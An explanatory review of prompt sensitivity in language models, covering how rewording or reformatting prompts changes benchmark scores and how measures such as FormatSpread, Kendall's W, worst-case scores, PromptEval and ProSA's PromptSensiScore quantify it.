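# Prompt sensitivity in language models: how it is measured, and whether it is a defect or a trait

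## What is prompt sensitivity?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to answer differently when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing what it asks. For example, one user might ask whether two objects in a picture are the same colour, while another asks whether they are different colours. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on 670 such questions about colour and material, each asked in both wordings. The two answers contradicted each other on 31.4% of the questions.

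Prompt sensitivity matters to users, who phrase the same request in many ways. It also matters to researchers, who compare models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers, and each question is normally worded in only one way. If a model would have answered differently under another wording, its score depends on the wording as well as the model.

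### Basic terms

A *prompt* is the text that a model receives. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the prompt from the *instance*, the specific thing a person wants done. The same instance can be written as many different prompts.

Benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of instances, and researchers rarely write a separate prompt for each. Instead, they use a *template*, which is fixed wording and layout with a gap where a program inserts each question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, defines a template as a function that takes a raw question with its label and returns the text of an instruction and the expected response. One of the ProSA templates gives the question, lists the options and ends with "Answer:". Another begins with a request that the model answer the following question. Swapping one template for the other changes every prompt in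 the benchmark without changing the instances.

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (the *token probability*). *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. The usual alternative, sampling, draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

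Evaluators can also use token probabilities to grade a multiple-choice question, by checking which option's text the model assigns the highest probability instead of reading a written answer. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, give an example from a question about electric charge. The correct option read "charge of -3". Its log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability, where values nearer zero mean more probable) was −9.3, level with the wrong option "charge of +3", which was selected. The researchers then tried several phrasings of each option and kept the most probable. The correct option rose to −6.5 as "negative three charge", while the wrong one rose to −8.6, so the model's choice was now correct.

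### Four sources of variation

Answers to one instance can vary because of random sampling, formatting, paraphrase or added context. Studies do not always keep these apart.

Random sampling can change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same, so if two wordings are run once each and the answers differ, the cause could be either the wording or the sampling. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured both effects. They gave four models about 400 questions from three benchmarks, with each question in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers per wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations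 of model and benchmark. The exception, LLaMA-3.1 8B on a benchmark where it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, is not very informative because nearly all its answers were wrong regardless of wording.

The gap between the two rates measures how much the wording changes the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. Two independent answers to different wordings disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two independent answers to the same wording disagree, on average over the two wordings, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The first probability exceeds the second by (*p* − *q*)². Qwen's excess of 10.6 percentage points therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of roughly 33 points in the chance of a correct answer. This is a large effect, though some questions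 may contribute most of it and others nothing.

Zhuo and colleagues use greedy decoding to make their results reproducible. It removes most of the sampling noise, but not all of it. Faghih and colleagues repeated greedy runs of a single wording and still found differences in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, because the software that runs the models does not behave identically every time. Across different wordings, also under greedy decoding, correctness differed in up to 16.4% of cases.

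*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates sampling noise from the effect of wording in another way. It runs one prompt with ten random seeds to estimate the noise, then runs thirty variants of the prompt at temperature 0 to estimate the effect of wording, and reports each as a standard deviation. A study that runs each prompt only once cannot separate the two. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Brittlebench* and treat their estimate of prompt effects as an upper bound. How much the limitation matters depends on the task. It can matter a good deal for creative writing, where *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to sampling within a model.

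Formatting covers upper and lower case, spacing, the separators between parts of a prompt, and the labels on answer options. Small spelling errors are similar, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) includes them in its definition. Formatting can affect results even when few readers would think the question had changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that labeling options "(1), (2)" instead of "A:, B:" was enough to reverse the ranking of four open-source models on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of elementary science questions. Sadrieh cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points that Sclar and colleagues found between equivalent formats.

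Paraphrasing changes the wording of a prompt. Faghih and colleagues illustrate it with "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave models the original version of each multiple-choice question and five paraphrases. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

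Such a figure means little unless the paraphrases preserve the meaning. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases and two others screen them for equivalence, and human annotators agreed with the screening on about 97–98% of the pairs they examined. Definitions of equivalence vary, however. Romanou and colleagues accept a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires the variants to share the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. A template that requests a bare letter and one that requests a worked explanation could therefore be equivalent under the first definition but not under the second.

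Added context is the disputed case. The question stays the same, but the prompt also includes a role for the model to play, an emotional appeal or a setting. Researchers often treat such additions as leaving the task unchanged. Zhuo and colleagues include role-playing and emotional support among their templates, and Romanou and colleagues include personas and emotional phrases. Jeong (2026) goes further in *MTI*, which introduces the Model Temperament Index, and varies the setting (a hospital or a boardroom), the framing (gains or losses) and the presence of an observer.

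However, context may carry information. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) observes that when a prompt contains a colleague's message or a retrieved document asserting an answer, a model that does not know the answer is often right to follow a confident claim. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), on debates between models, likewise cautions that changes of context "may legitimately alter a decision". The product of 17 and 23 is the same in a hospital and a boardroom, but good advice on how to deliver bad news may differ between them. Romanou and colleagues' test works well enough for the multiplication, since there is an expected answer to hold constant. It is much less useful where no single answer is correct, as with many of the questions people bring to chatbots.

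*Prompt sensitivity* here refers to changes in a model's output when a prompt is reformatted or paraphrased, and excludes variation from random sampling. Added context counts only if it gives the model no reason to answer differently, which is often debatable. Some authors also use the term in another sense. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, keep the instruction fixed and change the input, such as a sentence that the model must judge as grammatical or not. The right answer may change with the input, so a different output is not necessarily inconsistent.

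### A stable average can hide changing answers

Zhuo and colleagues criticize earlier research for looking mainly at whole datasets, running a benchmark under several templates and measuring how much the score changed. The score can stay the same even when individual answers change, as could happen if a model answered a four-question benchmark under two templates.

| Question | Template A | Template B |
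|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right |
| Score | 50% | 50% |

Two prompts can give a model the same overall score even if every answer changes from right to wrong or back between them. Comparing the scores then shows no sensitivity. ProSA's PromptSensiScore compares the answers question by question, so here it takes its maximum value of 1.

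If the scores under two templates differ by ten points, at least 10% of the answers changed in correctness. If the scores are equal, the share that changed could be anywhere from zero to a maximum that depends on the score. At 50%, every answer can change, as in the table. At 90%, at most 20% can, because only 10% of the answers under each template are wrong, and the most change occurs when the two sets of errors don't overlap. High-scoring models will therefore tend to look steady on this measure, partly because they make too few errors for many answers to change.

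Real models show milder versions of the same pattern. *SecJev* (2026) used 1,400 questions and a paraphrase of each to test models that make computer-security decisions. On the paraphrases, the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, fell from 95% to 89% accuracy on one task and rose from 88% to 95% on another, but it got only one fewer question right overall. On a third task, its accuracy moved by one point, although 23% of its predictions changed.

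Hua and colleagues argue that models are more robust than their reputation, but their figures also show that rewording a prompt can change whether an answer is correct. They drew 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, collected one model's answers under 12 templates, and had people mark them. The share of questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates ranged from 88% on the best benchmark to 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That may be fair for averages, but it doesn't fit GPQA-Diamond, where nearly half the sampled questions changed verdict at least once. Twelve is not an unreasonable number of templates to try for a question that many people will ask.

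The changes cancel out in the average partly because the same wording can help on some questions and hurt on others. Sadrieh finds that a single template is rarely the best or the worst for all questions, and that the interaction between template and question accounts for 54% of the variability in individual results. In an earlier paper, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih and colleagues make a related criticism of studies whose aggregate figures conceal instability in individual answers.

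Models with equal averages can also differ in how their correct answers are spread across wordings. In later work by Faghih and colleagues, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when results were averaged over wordings. But LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points more likely to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, and 9.3 points less likely to answer at least one correctly. Someone who asks a question once, in one wording, would do about equally well with either model. A company that needs every answer to be right when customers word the same question differently has reason to prefer LLaMA-3, while someone who can check the reply and try another wording has reason to prefer LLaMA-3.1.

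### Four readings

Researchers disagree about what this variation is. Some of their positions are compatible, since the grading may account for some of the changed verdicts and the model for others.

The most common view is that prompt sensitivity is a defect. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) states the premise of this view, that a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity is a measurement artifact that arises when rigid grading rules mark correct answers wrong because they come in an unexpected form. Jeong proposes that it is a trait, meaning a lasting disposition that varies between models and whose value depends on the setting. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), treat it as ordinary use of context, in which the prompt helps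 determine how the model interprets its input and so moves the answer in a particular direction.

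## How far does a benchmark score move when the prompt is reworded or reformatted?

Rewording or reformatting a prompt can change a benchmark score by less than one percentage point or by more than 70. The size of the change depends on the model, the task and the edit, and also on how many prompts the researchers try and how they summarize the results.

### Formatting alone

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how prompt formatting affects performance on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt included one or five worked examples (a "few-shot" prompt). They kept the wording and examples the same and changed only the formatting.

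The tool FormatSpread generates prompt formats from a small grammar. Each format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a gap for the text. FormatSpread can change the separators, the capitalization of the descriptors, the spacing between fields and the style of any numbering, but it cannot replace a descriptor with a synonym. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE: … ANSWER: …".

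The *spread* is the gap between the best and worst score over a set of formats. If *S*ᵢ is the model's accuracy under format *i*, then

spread = maxᵢ *S*ᵢ − minᵢ *S*ᵢ.

Running hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to search for only the most and least accurate formats. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. To find the best format, it repeatedly draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that do badly early on therefore get few further tests. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this search came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same budget equally among the formats came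 within 4 points.

With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The widely cited spread of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, is an extreme case, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of the LLaMA-2 models.

Tiny edits can cause these gaps. On a task where a model sorts passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels. The effect depends partly on how answers are graded. A single formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the researchers checked whether the output began with the expected answer, but in only 11% when they checked which option the model gave the highest probability.

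Trying more formats can only increase the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would increase it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Two spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of prompts. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, but even this comparison is imperfect because the researchers graded the two models differently. The spread is most useful to readers of a published score who want to know how different it might have been under another reasonable format.

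### Do models keep their rank?

Formats affect models unevenly, so changing the format can change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases where LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format. Under a different format, the other model won by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher using either format could have reported a clear winner.

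*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studied rankings on a larger scale, with 6.5 million individual tests across 20 models and 39 tasks. It reworded the instructions instead of changing the layout. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote most of the paraphrases, and people removed those that no longer described the task. This left about 240 instructions per task on LMENTRY, a set of simple language puzzles, and about 175 on BIG-bench Hard, which consists of tasks on which models had scored below the average person.

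A *rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if two instructions put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To compare many instructions at once, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. Without ties, it is related to the average rank correlation *r* between pairs of instructions by

*r* = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1),

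where *m* is the number of instructions. When *m* is in the hundreds, *W* and *r* are almost equal.

On the LMENTRY tasks, *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the order of the models depended heavily on the instruction. On BIG-bench Hard, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The difference may be partly because the BIG-bench Hard prompts included an example of the expected answer format and the researchers left out the smallest models.

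They also found that 15 of these 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. But a task with 240 instructions has 28,680 pairs, and the most extreme pair is a poor guide to how much the rankings would differ between two instructions picked at random. *W* is more informative here because it uses all the pairs.

Some individual differences are still large. The accuracy of the model Flan-T5-XL rose from 19% to 81% when the instruction changed from "Write a word that excludes the letter" to "Write a word that lacks the letter". The test was small, though. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* and report that some LMENTRY tasks have as few as 26 examples. The two percentages match 5 and 21 correct answers out of 26. That difference is too large to dismiss as noise, but smaller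 differences on the same task might be noise.

Rank correlation matters most to people who choose between models or publish leaderboards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that when the top models have similar scores, the gaps between them may be no larger than the effect of the prompt. It cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

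### Best, average and worst scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize scores across prompts depends on who will use the model. A developer who plans to insert every input into one fixed template can test many templates and keep the best, so the maximum score is what matters. They advise checking that template on new questions, since it may have scored highest partly by luck. They recommend that companies announcing a new model report the average score over many instructions.

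They also propose a combined score for choosing a model that will handle many tasks:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)].

The second factor lowers the combined score of models that do well only under a few instructions. For example, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place by maximum score on a task about rhyming words, with 0.74. But its average was only 0.17, so its combined score was 0.32. This model might suit a developer willing to search for the right instruction, but it is a poor choice if users write their own.

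People rarely test several wordings before asking a question, so Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how badly a model does when the wording is unfavourable. For each of a varied set of user requests, GPT-4 drafted ten paraphrases and people corrected them. An LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) compared each of the tested model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. The average of these probabilities is the *win rate*.

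Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2% across all the wordings. Its win rate was 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best, a gap of 45.48 points. This suggests that the same model could look roughly as good as GPT-4 Turbo or far worse, depending on the wording.

This gap is not comparable with the spreads above. Sclar and colleagues calculate a score for each format over the whole dataset and then take the highest and lowest. Cao and colleagues take the best and worst wording of each request and then average over requests. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for wording *i* of request *j*, and there are *N* requests, the *worst-case score* is

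worst-case score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ.

The worst-case score can never be higher than the score of the worst single template, and it is often much lower. In the earlier example of four questions and two templates, both templates scored 50%, so the spread was zero. But the model answered each question correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other, so the worst-case score was 0% and the best-case score was 100%.

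The worst-case score shows a company how poorly a model could perform if customers happen to choose bad wordings. It is not a forecast, because a customer would have to be very unlucky to choose the worst of eleven wordings every time. Random variation in the answers or the judge's verdicts would also widen the gap between the best-case and worst-case scores, since the calculation takes the highest and lowest of eleven scores for every request.

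Cao and colleagues found little overlap between the wordings that were bad for different models, and the overlap is even weaker than their labels suggest. They ranked the wordings of each request by how well each model did, and used Kendall's *W* to compare the models' rankings. For the two Gemma models, *W* averaged 0.548, which they describe as moderate consistency. But with only two rankings, unrelated orders give an average *W* of 0.5. Converting *W* to an average rank correlation with the formula above gives about 0.10 for the two Gemma models, 0.16 for the three Llama models and 0.11 for all seven models tested. Learning which wordings to use or avoid with one model would therefore help users little with another. Cao and colleagues also tried, without success, to predict bad wordings from the probability the model assigned to the prompt's text.

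Larger models' scores did not vary less. The standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, 16.3 for the 13-billion model and 15.6 for the 70-billion model. The smallest model had a low average, which left less room for its scores to fall, so these figures are better evidence that size did not reduce the variation than that it increased it.

### Estimating the whole distribution

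The maximum, average and minimum each describe one feature of the distribution of scores over templates. The whole distribution would serve users who need any of these figures, but testing 100 templates would normally require 100 times as many model answers as testing one. PromptEval, a method introduced by Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the distribution from a small fraction of those answers.

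It borrows a model from educational testing, where different students may take different questions and examiners must still compare them. In its simplest form, each template *i* has a quality θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

A template of quality 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2.

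PromptEval tests a small sample of template–question pairs, spread about evenly across templates and across questions. It then estimates the quality of each template and the difficulty of each question from the results, and uses these estimates to predict the probability of a correct answer for each untested pair. Averaging the real results and the predictions for each template gives its estimated score, and sorting the scores gives their distribution. Because the predictions account for question difficulty, a template that happened to get easy questions does not get an inflated score. More advanced versions also use features of the templates, such as their punctuation, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

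On MMLU, this method accurately estimated performance across 100 templates with about as much computation as running two. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. The 5th and 95th percentiles take more tests to estimate than the median, which is a drawback for companies that care most about inexperienced users.

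The simple model also assumes that a better template is better for every question, but Sadrieh found that the best template varies from question to question. This matters less for estimating a template's average score, which is what PromptEval is for, than it would for making predictions about individual questions.

The same researchers ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Over the whole benchmark, spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within individual subjects, however, most models had an average spread of around 10 points.

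The number of questions may explain much of this difference. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, or roughly 250 per subject. Suppose that switching between any two templates changes whether the model is right on 15% of questions, but that these changes are random and no template is better overall. With *n* questions, a template's score then has a standard deviation of √(0.15/(2*n*)), and the best and worst of 100 templates are typically about five standard deviations apart. That is a spread of about 9 points for 250 questions but only about 1 point for 14,000. A 10-point spread on one subject therefore shows that answers change, but it is weak evidence that some templates are better than others. The median spread of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, because the same assumptions give less than 3 points for their ten formats and 1,000 questions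 per task.

### Results on newer models

Most of the models above date from 2024 or earlier. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer ones with an even smaller edit, changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, the spread across separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Random changes in individual answers could not produce gaps this large over so many questions, so some separators must be worse in general. Choosing the separator could put any of the compared models in first place.

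GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 separator characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The score with "?" was about four standard deviations below the average and alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so GPT-4o was much steadier across the other separators than its spread of 45.6 points suggests.

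A line break, which is a natural way to separate examples, was among the best options. Few people would use a question mark, which caused large losses, but so did "&" and "#", which people do use to separate items. Using a larger model did not solve the problem. On a test of common sense, scores varied by 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples helped more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

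Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, covers more kinds of change and more recent models. The researchers altered the questions of existing benchmarks in four ways. They introduced errors, such as typos and missing spaces; padded the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; added context, such as a persona; and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

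| Model | Word errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

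In Brittlebench, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, with GPT-5 the exception. This looks very different from Mizrahi and colleagues' results, but Brittlebench uses only three kinds of paraphrase, so it has far fewer chances to find a bad one. Romanou and colleagues add that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language.

Word errors lowered every model's score, by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of alteration, and few users make that many typos. The effect of padding varied most, from less than 1 point for GPT-5 to more than 21 for the smallest Llama. With padding, the two commercial models did better than all the open ones.

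A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change in the order, however small, so the rank correlations with the original order are more informative. They averaged 0.87 to 0.91 when the researchers split words or added spaces around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 when they padded prompts with quotation marks or line breaks. For comparison, swapping two neighbouring models in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94. Splitting words or spacing out punctuation therefore tended to cause one or two small swaps, while padding changed the order more.

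Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in correctness comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. If a model answers question *j* correctly under a fraction *p*ⱼ of the prompts, the prompt's share is

share = average of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)],

where *p̄* is the average of *p*ⱼ over all questions. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator. The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, although these figures include some random variation between runs.

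The newest commercial models in these studies, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are from 2025, so the figures may not hold for models released in 2026. In the main tests, models had to give an answer letter directly, and GPT-5 was limited to minimal reasoning, but many people now use models that reason at length before answering. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, it answered more questions correctly, but its average loss from word errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

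## How does ProSA measure sensitivity question by question?

ProSA measures how often changing the prompt turns a right answer to a question into a wrong one, or the reverse. Zhuo and colleagues summarize these changes in a single number, the PromptSensiScore (PSS). PSS reflects changes that would cancel out in a benchmark average, but its possible values depend heavily on the model's accuracy.

### The formula

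To calculate PSS, a researcher puts one question to a model in several prompts, scores each answer, and compares the scores two at a time. If *Y*(*p*ᵢ) is the score with prompt *i* and there are *n* prompts, the question's own score is

*S* = Σ |*Y*(*p*ᵢ) − *Y*(*p*ⱼ)| / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

The sum runs over every pair of prompts, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. PSS is the average of *S* over all the questions.

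When answers are simply right (1) or wrong (0), a pair adds 1 to the sum if exactly one of its two answers is right. ProSA uses 12 prompts, which make 66 pairs. An appendix works through some examples. If one answer in 12 is wrong, it differs from the 11 right ones, so *S* = 11/66 = 0.17. If three are wrong, each differs from the nine right ones, so *S* = 27/66 = 0.41. With *k* right answers out of *n*, the number of differing pairs is *k*(*n* − *k*), which gives

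*S* = 2*k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

| Right answers out of 12 | Differing pairs | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 11 | 0.17 |
| 2 or 10 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 3 or 9 | 27 | 0.41 |
| 4 or 8 | 32 | 0.48 |
| 5 or 7 | 35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.55 |

A question scores 0 whether the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. The first answer that differs from the rest also raises the score much more than later ones do. For example, the first error adds 0.17, while the sixth adds less than 0.02.

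With right-or-wrong scoring, PSS is the probability that two different prompts, picked at random from the set, lead to different verdicts on a randomly picked question. It depends less on the number of prompts than the spread or the worst-case score does, because it averages over all pairs and doesn't tend to rise or fall when the new prompts resemble the old ones.

The largest possible PSS depends on the number of prompts. It can reach 1 only when there are two prompts, although *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* describes it as ranging from 0 to 1. With ProSA's 12 prompts, no question can score above 36/66, or about 0.55, so a PSS of 0.3 is more than half of the maximum.

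The formula also works with partial scores. Suppose a judge scores three answers to the same request at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The pairwise differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so *S* is their average, 0.47.

### Do the 12 templates ask for the same thing?

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on four datasets, using greedy decoding and 12 hand-written templates in four styles. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, which reuses the templates on 11 smaller models, lists the multiple-choice versions. Three templates contain little beyond the question and its options, and differ in details such as whether each option has its own line. Three are polite requests, such as "Please answer the following question". Three mention a helpful AI assistant, and the last three ask for a reply of A, B, C or D.

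Role-play and emotional appeals can change what a prompt asks for, but ProSA's multiple-choice versions are mild. The role is always an AI assistant, which a chat model already is, and the templates that seem to represent the emotional style contain nothing more emotional than "please". Few readers would expect these templates to change the answer to a science question. Their mildness also makes them weak evidence about the effects of stronger personas and appeals.

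In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried much stronger rewording on programming tasks. They rewrote problems to sound like developers with different personalities and in eight emotional states, including anxious, frustrated and excited. Their introduction contrasts a formal request to implement a function with a message from a developer who is stuck on the same problem at 2 a.m. and asks for "any ideas". They treat both as asking for the same thing, though the second developer might prefer a hint to finished code. The variants they tested limit this problem by keeping the function's signature unchanged, so the prompt still shows what code the model should produce.

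In ProSA's prompts, asking for a letter undermines equivalence more than adding a role or a polite phrase does. Two sentences of explanation would satisfy "Please answer the following question" but would fit poorly if the prompt had requested only a letter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires equivalent prompts to share an answer format, so it would not count these two as equivalent.

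Three of the 12 templates ask for a letter, so 27 of the 66 comparisons for each question are between a template that asks for one and a template that doesn't. If that request alone decided whether an answer counted as correct, the question would score 0.41. The average over all 66 pairs doesn't separate the effect of the request from the effects of other differences in wording. Two of the letter templates repeat a polite template word for word and add only the request, so comparing each with the template it repeats would show how much the request matters.

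### Accuracy puts a ceiling on PSS

High accuracy limits PSS with 12 templates, as it does with two. To find the limit for any number of prompts, let *x* be the share of prompts with which the model gets a particular question right, and let *a* be the average of *x* over all questions, which is the model's average accuracy. With right-or-wrong scoring, a question's score is

*S* = 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *n*/(*n* − 1).

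The average of *x*(1 − *x*) over all questions equals *a*(1 − *a*) − *V*, where *V* is the variance of *x* between questions. Therefore

PSS = [2*n*/(*n* − 1)] × [*a*(1 − *a*) − *V*].

A variance is never negative, so PSS cannot exceed

ceiling = 2*a*(1 − *a*)*n*/(*n* − 1).

*V* is large when a model almost always gets some questions right and almost never gets others right, and zero when it has the same success rate on every question. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes the two extremes for an accuracy of 0.5. The model either gets the same half of the questions right every time or has a 50% chance on each question. With 12 prompts, PSS is 0 in the first case. In the second, it reaches its maximum of 0.55 if the model answers each question correctly under exactly six of the prompts.

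| Average accuracy | Ceiling on PSS with 12 prompts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.52 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.46 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.35 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.20 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.10 |

A model with 95% or 5% accuracy will therefore have a lower PSS than many models with 70% accuracy, regardless of how it responds to prompts. This complicates comparisons between models and between datasets, since a dataset of moderate difficulty leaves the most room for answers to change.

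### "Unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities"

Zhuo and colleagues distinguish "unstable geniuses", models that perform well but vary with the prompt, from "stable mediocrities", which are steadier but less capable. Their results on HumanEval provide an example. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and accuracy is the share for which the model's code passes the tests.

| Model | Average accuracy | PSS | Ceiling | PSS as a share of its ceiling |
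|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 80% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Llama3-70B | about 71% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 16% |

GPT-4o varied about twice as much as the other model, even though its higher accuracy left it less room to vary, so allowing for accuracy makes the contrast larger. The choice of problems is also unlikely to explain the difference in PSS, which is 0.08. Since no problem can score above 0.55, the standard error of that difference is at most about 0.024 if the two models' results are independent.

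The last column shows the share of the variation in correctness that comes from the prompt, which Romanou and colleagues also estimate in Brittlebench. This share equals 1 − *V*/[*a*(1 − *a*)].

This share is better than raw PSS for comparing models of different accuracy, but it depends on which questions are in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right with exactly half of the prompts. Its PSS is at the ceiling, so the share is 100%. If the benchmark then gains 100 questions that the model always gets right and 100 that it always gets wrong, its accuracy is still 50%, but the share falls to 33%, even though the model responds to the original questions as before. Researchers should therefore compare shares only on the same benchmark, and preferably between models that find similar questions difficult.

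Neither number measures how many problems are affected. Llama3-70B's PSS of 0.07 could come from about 13% of the problems, each with an even split of right and wrong answers, or from 42% of the problems, each with one result that differs from the rest. For GPT-4o, the possible range is roughly 28% to 90%. The prompt could therefore have made a difference on more problems for Llama3-70B than for GPT-4o, though this is not especially likely.

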